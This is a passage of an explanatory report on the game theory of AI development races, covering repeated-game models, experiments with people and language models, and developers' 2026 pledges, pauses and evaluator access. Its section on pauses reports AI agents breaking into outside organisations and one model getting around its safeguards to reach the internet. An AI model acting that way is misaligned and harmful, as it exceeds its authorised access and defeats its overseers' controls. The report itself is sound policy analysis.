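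In the LessWrong model, fear of losing can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, because the crossover between the two games doesn't depend on the loser's payoff. But it makes a pause much harder to start. With a 20% chance of disaster, Row needs to be 44% sure that Column will pause if losing is scored at −10, and 80% sure if Row considers losing as bad as the disaster itself, at −90. Row would struggle to be that sure if Column could be building in secret. Ash is wrong about the chance of disaster needed for a pause to be possible, but he has good reason to doubt that one would hold without inspections.

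Such fears could lead governments to take very large risks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative were lagging behind a rival. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that this reasoning undermines itself. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race for it also raises the risk of war between the great powers, loss of control, and damage to democracy at home. They conclude that states that care most about survival are in what they call a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, similarly argues that going fast isn't clearly good for the racers, "even selfishly".

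A developer can accept all of this and still race if it trusts itself more than it trusts its rivals. Suppose each of two developers thinks that its own AI has an 8% chance of causing a disaster and the other's has a 30% chance. Each then expects a payoff of 2 if it builds alone, 0 if neither builds, −16 if both build and −34 if only the other builds. Both believe they are in a prisoner's dilemma. An outsider who applied the 30% figure to both would say that they were in a stag hunt and that neither would gain by breaking a pause.

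## When rival developers would restrain themselves without an enforcer

Most of the models in the previous section let each side choose only once. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that letting their two states make a sequence of moves would be more realistic. AI developers can watch each other for years and change speed at any time, so they may be able to keep an agreement by responding to betrayal, as players of a repeated game do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when this would work for two firms that care only about profit.

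### Two firms and a safety line

In their model, each firm can develop AI at any speed from zero to a maximum. Safety research and public institutions also advance, at a steady rate that neither firm controls. There is no danger while both firms' AI stays within what this safety work can handle. Once the leading firm's AI exceeds that limit, a disaster can happen at any moment, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. Until a disaster happens, each firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does.

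A racing firm goes at full speed, which is one unit of capability per unit of time. Safety advances at a rate g between 0 and 1, and a pacing firm goes at speed g to stay level with the safety line. A unit of a firm's own progress raises the logarithm of its profit by α, and a unit of its rival's progress lowers it by β, which is smaller than α. In Fudenberg and Koh's main example, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, so a unit of progress multiplies a firm's own profit by about 7.4 and divides its rival's by about 2.7. The firms discount future profits at a rate r of 3 per unit of time.

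The hazard, λ, is the rate at which disaster strikes. At a hazard of 0.9, the chance of disaster is about 0.9% in each hundredth of a unit of time. In the example, the hazard starts at zero on the safety line and grows as the leader moves beyond it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore calculate an effective hazard, here 0.9, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the safety line worth the same to the firms.

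### Three levels of danger

Each firm's profit grows at the rate α − β when both firms race and at g(α − β) when both pace. Racing therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to the growth rate, which is 0.5 in the example. If the effective hazard is below 0.5, the extra growth is worth more to the firms than the risk, so both would rather race than pace.

A second cutoff exists because the danger depends only on the leading firm. A leader that slows down to the speed of safety work removes the danger until its rival catches up. Slowing down reduces the leader's growth by (1 − g)α, which is 1 in the example. If the effective hazard is above 1, the leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never does.

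| Effective hazard | In the example | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing only |

In these equilibria, each firm's speed depends only on the current positions of the two firms and the safety line.

In the middle range, the firms would face a prisoner's dilemma if each had to choose once and for all between pacing and racing. Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.9 whenever either firm is beyond the safety line. The table gives each firm's total discounted profit as a multiple of its starting profit per unit of time.

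| | Column always paces | Column always races |
|---|---|---|
| **Row always paces** | 0.400, 0.400 | 0.256, 0.417 |
| **Row always races** | 0.417, 0.256 | 0.345, 0.345 |

Each firm does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both pace than if both race. If the hazard were below 0.5, the game would be deadlock, in which both firms prefer mutual racing to mutual pacing. If it were above 1, the game would be a stag hunt, in which each firm does best to pace as long as the other does too.

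Firms can escape the dilemma if each can see whether the other is racing. If Row starts racing, Column immediately races too, so Row gets 0.345 instead of the 0.417. Fudenberg and Koh show that, as long as the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, the firms can pace forever if and only if pacing is worth at least as much to them as mutual racing. A grim trigger can sustain this, since a firm's best response to a racing rival is to race too. In an ordinary repeated game, players must also be patient enough to pass up a one-round gain from cheating, but here the rival responds too quickly for cheating to bring any gain.

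### Who slows down first

Racing is also an equilibrium in the middle range, so two firms that are already racing may not stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the leader is on the safety line with a capability of 0.20, and its rival is at 0.10. If the leader paces, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. If the rival then keeps racing and the leader has to join in, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety and ends up with 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced all along.

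If the rival paces after catching up, however, the leader gets about 0.370. Slowing down first therefore lowers the leader's payoff by 1.5% if the rival doesn't join in and raises it by 7% if the rival does, so the leader should try it if the chance of the rival joining in is above about 17%. This requires much less trust than most of the pauses in the previous section, because the leader can start racing again as soon as it sees that its rival won't cooperate.

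Firms can also wait too long to pause. In this model, AI that is beyond the safety line remains dangerous during a pause until safety work catches up. With a constant hazard of 0.9, two tied firms would rather keep racing than pause if they are more than about 0.06 units beyond the line. They would get that far after racing for only 0.12 units of time.

Faster safety work lowers both cutoffs. With the hazard constant at 0.9, raising the speed of safety work, g, from 0.5 to 0.6 makes pacing the only equilibrium, while cutting it to 0.05 makes racing the only one. If the hazard instead grows in proportion to how far the leader is past the line, faster safety work has less effect, because firms that race only slightly faster than safety advances face little danger. Racing can then remain an equilibrium even when safety advances at nearly full speed.

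### Progress that rivals can't see

AI companies usually have unreleased models. To allow for this, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each new model stays inside the firm for a time L, during which the rival can't see it and it neither earns money nor creates danger. A firm can then race in secret for time L and build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival responds.

With a constant hazard of 0.9, cheating in this way is worth

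0.417 − 0.072e^(−2.4L).

This is 0.345 with no lag and approaches 0.417 as the lag, L, gets longer. Pacing is worth 0.400, so the firms can keep pacing only if L is at most 0.61. At that limit, a cheat would be 0.30 ahead when its rival found out. Its profit would then be 36% higher than if the two were tied at the same level, and would remain so until a disaster.

| Constant hazard | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
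|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Pacing can't last |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any length |

The units are arbitrary, so these figures don't translate into months. But they suggest that an informal agreement would be hard to sustain between firms that think the danger is only moderate, because such firms can tolerate very little secrecy. Joint racing also remains an equilibrium at any lag, even when the hazard is above 1. If two firms are tied, one can't remove the danger by slowing down alone, because the other becomes the leader.

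Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms may benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests AI models, monitor the work from inside the firm. The evaluator would only have to tell each firm about the other's progress soon enough for the threat of a renewed race to work, and wouldn't need any power to punish.

### When stopping is final

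In an earlier companion paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) consider firms that can't restart after stopping. Here the danger comes from building more advanced AI rather than from having it, so the danger ends once both firms have stopped.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, competition pushes them further than a monopolist would go, but only up to a limit. In one of the paper's examples, a monopolist would stop after about 1.9 units of progress, while two competing firms might go on to 3.5, where the hazard is almost twice as high. They go no further because each firm knows that if it stops there, its rival will see this and prefer to stop too.

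If the news takes too long to arrive, there can be an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops, and disaster is then certain. If the news arrives fast enough, both firms eventually stop, but each would prefer to stop second. Under some further conditions, they overshoot the limit by an average distance that is at most proportional to the average delay.

Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop. This reverses the example in which a selfish player cooperated because the opponent might be a committed reciprocator. If each firm has little confidence that its rival is rational, both race until disaster. With moderate confidence, stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria. With high confidence, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever.

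At moderate levels of confidence, faster news of a rival's decision to stop can make a firm less willing to stop first. A firm that would stop immediately if news were slow may prefer to wait if it would soon hear that its rival had stopped. If news travels faster still, stopping first is again the better choice. A small improvement in monitoring could therefore discourage restraint even where a large one would not.

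### Why information helps in one model and hurts in another

In the one-shot race in which teams choose how much safety to give up, information made disaster more likely. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that we might encourage teams to keep their private knowledge secret when capability matters a lot or enmity is high. Fudenberg and Koh recommend letting an evaluator in, which is nearly the opposite.

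The main difference is whether the teams can respond to each other. Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose their safety levels once, so a leader who learns that another team is close behind can't offer to take more care if the other team does the same, or punish a team that doesn't. Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn about each other while they can still change speed, so a firm that cheats can expect its rival to react. Both models make a disaster equally bad for every team, so the shared disaster doesn't explain the difference.

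The two models also deal with different information. Armstrong and colleagues vary what teams know about ability, as does *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which compares unknown, private and public capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh vary how soon a firm learns what its rival has been doing. It may be dangerous for a developer to know exactly how close its rival is but still useful for it to know that the rival has slowed down. An evaluator inside a company would find it hard to report either fact without revealing something about the other.

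### What the firms have to know

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms agree on the hazard and on the speed of safety work, but real developers don't. As in the LessWrong model, when developers disagree about the danger, one that thinks it is small enough will race regardless and draw in a more worried rival. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also can't speed up safety work by spending more on it, although real developers can.

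The firms also count only their own lost profits as the cost of a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms cared about the harm to everyone else. It would be harder if a firm expected a disaster to ruin only its rival.

Both papers focus on two firms. The argument for a limit on the race in *Racing to Ruin* extends to more firms if every firm sees immediately when another stops, because each can then stop knowing that the rest will follow. But more firms also have more secrets to monitor.

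### People in a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a repeated race. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Each participant played a company competing against one other. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

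Each player earned 1 point in a round if both chose safe and 2 if both chose unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players got 50 each. But a winner or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk, p, of 10%, 60% or 90%.

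Two players who always choose safe each earn 9 points from nine rounds and 50 from the tie, for a total of 59. Two who always choose unsafe each earn 18 + 50 = 68, but keep it only with probability 1 − p. Mutual safety therefore has the higher expected score when 59 > 68(1 − p), or when p is above about 13%.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Always unsafe against always safe | Always safe against always unsafe |
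|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

When players are limited to these two strategies, the game is deadlock at a maximum risk of 10% and a stag hunt at 60% and 90%. It is a prisoner's dilemma only when the maximum risk is between about 13% and 51%, a range the experiment didn't test. In the stag hunts, always choosing safe is the better strategy if the chance that the other player will do the same is above 68% at a maximum risk of 60%, or above just 3% at 90%.

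The players' choices were much less sensitive to risk. From the second round on, they chose unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted a difference between the two higher risk levels, but they found none. Players' attitudes to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, didn't predict their choices.

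Participants made unsafe choices less often at 60% and 90% risk than at 10%, but this difference is also uncertain. The researchers added the 10% group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. After the researchers adjusted for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between risk levels were no longer statistically clear.

Players may have chosen unsafe so often partly because they could cheat a little. In a nine-round race against someone who always chooses safe, a player who chooses unsafe just once wins by half a step. Even at a maximum risk of 90%, that player has only a 10% chance of a setback and can expect about 99 points instead of 59. Always choosing safe is therefore not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels once players can use strategies that respond to the other player.

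Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other explanations after seeing the results. The clearest pattern was that players copied each other. The odds that a player would choose the unsafe option were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. This resembles tit for tat and fits the idea that developers would match a rival's restraint or speed.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After both players chose safe in a round, each additional step that a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant, and it wasn't significant when the researchers excluded players' first moves. After both chose unsafe, the estimates suggest that players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose unsafe again.

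The experiment also differs from Fudenberg and Koh's model in who bears the risk. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, and a player who lost the race couldn't have one. Falling behind therefore protected players, whereas a developer that falls behind in a real race could still be harmed by a disaster its rival causes. The 100-point prize was also worth only £2.

### Language models in the same race

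In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven AI language models play the same two-player game. Over the first five rounds, the models' average rates of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 made the unsafe choice 22% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 did so 33% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, came closest to the human average of 56%.

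Players with similar averages could still behave differently. Pham and colleagues compared the players' first five rounds with eleven common patterns. People's games included all eleven, but 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three mostly safe ones, and half of GPT-5.4-nano's fitted none. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of what both people and Claude Sonnet 5 would do next, whereas GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on the gap between the players.

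The researchers also ran races with three to five players. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33% when it was last, which suggests that falling behind led it to take more risks. But when a sentence in its instructions gave it a personality from the top third of a risk-taking scale, the pattern reversed, and it chose unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%).

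Such models may also not follow the game well. In a separate test, Pham and colleagues questioned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that wasn't one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but reconstructed the current state of the race only 37% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. A model that can't work out who is ahead may still make plausible moves, but these can't show how it responds to falling behind.

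## What AI developers have promised and what they have done

Players in the race experiments saw their opponents' choices after every round, but AI developers mostly see each other's announcements and products. When one developer says it has paused, the others have to judge whether it has, what it gave up, and whether it hopes they will do the same. The table applies these questions to the main moves from February to the end of November 2026.

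| Move | Was it costly? | Could rivals see it? | Did it depend on rivals? | Did they answer in kind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February: Anthropic drops its promise to hold back alone | No, it removed a constraint | Yes | Yes | There was no restraint to answer |
| June: Anthropic pledges to slow down if its rivals do | Only if they slow down | Yes | Yes | No, not all of them slowed down |
| July: employees ask for ways to slow the whole field | Very little | Yes | Yes, it calls for joint action | Staff of several rivals signed |
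| August: OpenAI pauses some training | Yes | Only the announcement | No, it followed an attack by its own AI | Anthropic paused some work after its own incidents |
| September: Anthropic offers access to outside evaluators | Somewhat | Yes | No | Yes, OpenAI made the same offer |
| September: OpenAI pauses again and shelves a model | Yes | The missing release, but not the training | No, it followed another incident and worrying tests | No clear sign |
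| November: OpenAI publishes internal training scores | Yes | Yes, but they can't check them | No | Not by the end of the month |
| November: Anthropic delays its next model | Probably | Only the announcement | No | OpenAI proposed shared limits |

### Promises to hold back alone or together

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy never to train a model unless adequate safety measures were already in place. The promise applied whatever other companies did. In a prisoner's dilemma, a selfish rival has no reason to return unconditional cooperation.

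Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it didn't make sense to commit alone while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to the entertainment site Attack of the Fanboy. Under the new policy, Anthropic will delay development if it thinks it is leading the race and the risk of catastrophe is significant. Reports differ on what else it promised. The Next Web says Anthropic now commits only to matching its competitors' safety efforts, while Attack of the Fanboy says it promised to match or surpass them.

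Asking only the leader to delay makes some sense. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down can remove the danger until its rival catches up, whereas a firm that is behind can't. But two developers a few weeks apart can each believe that the other is ahead, and then neither has to delay.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave the company credit for announcing the change in advance. He still thought it had broken promises that people had relied on, and that this would make it harder for labs and governments to trust each other later. Anthropic had kept the promise until doing so seemed to require a large sacrifice, so anyone who hears its next promise has to ask whether it would keep that one under the same conditions.

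In June Anthropic said it would expect to slow down if its rivals verifiably did the same. The blog Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will." Conditional promises can also fail when everyone is sincere. If Anthropic will slow down once OpenAI has, and OpenAI will slow down once Anthropic has, both can keep their word without slowing down. One of them has to slow down first, or they need a way to do it at the same time.

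The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July asked for help in developing the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, but they didn't call for a slowdown. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind.

These people gave up little by signing, and their signatures did not commit their companies to anything. Signing could still matter in a stag hunt because it could change what the companies expect of each other. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that developers may need to coordinate. Each company could now see that senior people at its rivals had the same worry. But Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally",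 and the statement did not change that.

### Pauses after incidents

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice in the following months. In July, its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* said the company was strengthening its safeguards because of the break-in and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety.

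According to OpenAI's later post *Path to Astra*, the two-week pause covered the training that prepares models for release, and the company delayed its largest planned run until August 28. OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September.

Later that month, another OpenAI model got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models again, and on September 28 it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. In a statement on November 30, the company said it had paused "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

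KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns* lists similar incidents at other developers. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. A Meta model broke into another company during a security test, after a configuration error left it connected to the internet. Anthropic said in its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

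These pauses were probably expensive, but they are weak evidence of whether a company would hold back if a rival did. A developer racing as hard as it could might also stop when its model attacks outsiders, because continuing could bring lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. OpenAI was also short of computing power in September. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan so it could keep serving existing ones. A company in that position gives up less than usual by training more slowly.

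Siddiqui, citing Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that month that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with other labs but might have trouble getting them to agree.

### An offer to let evaluators in

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to slow down. In 2023 he had thought this made little sense, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He changed his mind because AI was speeding up AI research and because the attack on Hugging Face suggested what a more capable group of agents might do. He thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

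Amodei proposed that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that their governments try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic could not do either alone, but it committed to letting in outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

The evaluators would come from an organisation such as METR and have much the same access as employees. They would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. He said they were needed because, although Anthropic's own reports ran to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit." Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes this as an admission that a long report isn't necessarily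 complete.

A developer that lets evaluators in shows trade secrets to outsiders and risks an embarrassing report. Doing so also makes its later promises easier to believe, which is why Fudenberg and Koh recommend it. Altman said he agreed "that we need to pace the frontier", according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*, and OpenAI matched the offer. This is the clearest case in 2026 of one developer taking a step that could hurt it and a rival doing the same.

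Both companies have since given evaluators some access. thezvi says neither gives them quite as much as employees have, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect and finds the arrangement expensive and annoying.

The evaluators have already produced some unflattering information. METR studied Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that its models' ability to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR attributed much of the speedup to help from AI itself. Anthropic had been calling for a slowdown during this time, and outsiders learned of the speedup because the company had given METR access.

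### Why a rival might copy a safety measure

Amodei's own explanation of why one company's restraint can spread, which he calls a "race to the top", relies less on retaliation than on competition for staff and customers. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that when someone takes a job at Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

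In the payoff table, losing recruits lowers a company's payoff for defecting on a cooperator. If a company gains 2 points by cutting corners but loses researchers worth 2.5, it does better to take care even if nobody retaliates. This incentive works best for measures that recruits can see and that don't slow a company down much, so it works better for publishing a safety report than for skipping a year of training.

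Amodei acknowledges that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, but that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. thezvi objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into both races at once. That may be a fair tradeoff if its safety practices are good enough, but he thinks they are "still woefully inadequate". He also suspects that some recruits mention a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants them to.

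### How the other developers responded

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right" after the September essay, according to the news agency ANI, but the post did not commit xAI to anything. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, wrote in a comment on the July letter that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had supported having the ability to slow down. His support came before the September essay.

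Google's conduct gives rivals less evidence to rely on than Chan's comment does. In September, Google disclosed that its Gemini AI had hacked into three companies about four months earlier, in May. KTVU says the company disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal asked. At the end of September, Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, with restricted access at first, 9to5Google reported.

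In September, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied instead that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and noted that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety concerns, according to the Indian news site ETV Bharat. That delay was also a form of restraint, but it required nothing of other companies. If each company delays only over concerns about its own model, the least concerned company sets the pace for the rest.

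Chinese developers matter to this exchange even if they take no part in it. Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos models from general release between February and June while it built stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by October Anthropic was saying a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Restraint by American companies gives Chinese companies a reason to slow down only if they expect the Americans to speed up again otherwise, and Amodei did not offer them such a deal.

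### Six weeks and fourteen days

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The company wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what people intend. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him as saying that no incident caused the delay.

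Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable. It could use the new model for safety and security work immediately. The rule, which Amodei called an experiment, is meant to slow the cycle in which each model helps to build the next, though researchers could keep using the previous model during the two weeks.

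The company also planned to move more than 100 additional engineers to safety work, according to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026). It had also paused the general release of new frontier models, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports.

Amodei argued that six weeks was a long delay because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it. The delay looks smaller in light of METR's estimate. A company working at twice last year's speed would still get about 1.8 times as far as it did last year, even if the delay stopped all progress for six weeks. Anthropic said it would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

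A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers could raise these limits as safety methods improved, but would have to show adequate safeguards to pass each one. Altman and Brockman also said they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and that every leading lab should be willing to commit to this.

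The September pause that OpenAI cited was not quite equivalent to Anthropic's delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that the pause had followed an incident, whereas Anthropic called its delay proactive. Constantin points out that OpenAI didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it or what would happen to one that didn't. OpenAI did identify the problem such limits are meant to solve. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company complained of making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals had comparable standards.

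OpenAI had given up more the week before, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's scores for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He proposed basing the first shared limit on that measure. Companies usually keep such figures secret, and he accepted that they would show competitors where OpenAI stood. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* noted that comparable figures from other labs were not available.

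An agreement to limit perplexity would have a serious loophole. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI built them almost three years apart. Nearly all the improvement in between came from later stages of training, which the score doesn't capture. A developer could therefore have obeyed a limit on perplexity for most of that time and raced anyway. Scores are also hard to compare between companies because each prepares its text differently, and outsiders can't check OpenAI's scores because it measured them on private code.

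### The sceptics and the companies

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues against taking Anthropic's delay at face value. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The company also decides when its security is good enough and what counts as safety work, which is exempt from the 14-day wait for research. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway.

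Some evidence supports Anthropic's account. The documents it filed on October 26 for its sale of shares to the public already mentioned a delay of more than a month. A false statement in such a filing can have legal consequences, so Tech Trenches accepts that the company did postpone something. Another reader thought that an employee would expose a fake pause. That is plausible at a company where many of the staff care about safety, but someone who knows the training schedule would have to be willing to risk their job.

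The sceptics also point out that the companies kept releasing products. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and new versions of Fable and Mythos on November 9, ten days before its shares began trading. The Washington Post made the same observation about both OpenAI and Anthropic. Amodei had said in September that pacing didn't mean halting training or technical progress, so the releases don't contradict him. But a rival looking only at Anthropic's products would have seen little sign of a slowdown.

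The cost of the delay is also unclear. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the essay may have contributed little to the rise. If investors do reward delays, a company that intends to race can also profit by announcing one, and its rivals should then give such announcements less weight.

Anthropic replies that it has repeatedly given up money for safety. When Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI criticised the company in October, Amodei listed nine such decisions. He said that holding back Mythos had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", and that strict safeguards against biological weapons gave competitors a selling point against it. These are the company's own estimates, but customers did have to wait four months for Mythos.

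A third suspicion is that restraint serves the companies already in front. A shared limit close to today's best models would let OpenAI and Anthropic keep selling those models while making it harder for anyone to overtake them. Outside evaluators also burden small developers more than large ones. Amodei complains that whenever Anthropic asks for rules, people accuse it of trying to shape regulation for its own benefit. OpenAI says it wants a market in which many companies can succeed. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes its argument that shared standards would keep more cautious companies from falling behind.

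Both could be right. Two players in a prisoner's dilemma gain from cooperating, so a profit motive doesn't make their restraint fake. But the members of a price-fixing cartel also cooperate, and their customers pay higher prices as a result. Whether a slowdown helps anyone besides the companies depends on how they use the time.

### What a rival can infer from a pause

Suppose Row thinks there is a 20% chance that Column is a reciprocator, who will hold back as long as Row does, and an 80% chance that Column will race whatever happens. Column then pauses. How much Row should change its mind depends on how likely each type was to pause. The percentages in the table's first two columns are illustrative.

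| What Column does | Chance a reciprocator would do it | Chance a racer would do it | Row's new estimate that Column is a reciprocator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses after its own AI attacks someone | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| Announces a delay nobody can check | 80% | 40% | 33% |
| Makes a delay that an evaluator confirms | 80% | 10% | 67% |

In the LessWrong model with a 20% chance of disaster, Row needed to be at least 44% sure that Column would pause before it would pause too. With these numbers, only the delay that an evaluator confirms meets that threshold. OpenAI's pauses in August and September belong in the first row. Anthropic's delay is closer to the second row than the third, because outsiders have to rely on the company's own account of its dates. The evaluators now working inside both companies could confirm such dates if they had access to the training schedules and permission to report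 on them.

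## Law, inspection and threats between AI developers

An evaluator working inside an AI company can report that the company has broken a promise to slow down, but can't make the company keep it. An enforcer has to detect the breach, work out who committed it, and impose a penalty that outweighs the gain.

### Fines in Europe and audits in Illinois

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that provide general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, and require a provider to withdraw it from the European market.

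These powers help the Commission detect breaches, although it still depends heavily on what companies tell it. It is usually easy to tell which company is responsible, because few can build a frontier model. This is harder when an AI system attacks someone, as with Gemini's break-ins, which Google disclosed only about four months later.

The Act does not limit how fast a company may develop AI, so a company that has done the required safety work can start training its next model whenever it likes. The fines can therefore discourage racing only when a company races by skipping some of that work.

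Suppose a developer has an annual turnover of €60 billion, so a fine capped at 3% of turnover could reach €1.8 billion. It can race only by skipping a risk assessment that the law requires. If each point in the usual payoff table is worth €1 billion, the developer gains €2 billion by racing when its rival holds back and €1 billion when its rival also races. The turnover and payoff figures are invented.

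| Chance of receiving the maximum fine | Expected fine | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | €0.9 billion | Racing is still dominant |
| 80% | €1.4 billion | The game becomes chicken |
| 100% | €1.8 billion | Still chicken |

Even if punishment were certain, holding back would be the dominant move only if the expected fine exceeded €2 billion. A fine of 3% of annual revenue is about what a company takes in over 11 days, whereas a successful race could put it months ahead of its rivals.

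Withdrawing the model from Europe could cost more. If the developer earned a fifth of its turnover there, a three-month withdrawal would cost it €3 billion in sales. The lost profit would be smaller, but some customers might never come back.

Illinois has an audit law for frontier developers. Audits make it harder for a company to hide that it has neglected its safety rules. Like the European rules, they don't limit how quickly the company may train its next model, but they may slow it down by adding work.

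### The White House accord

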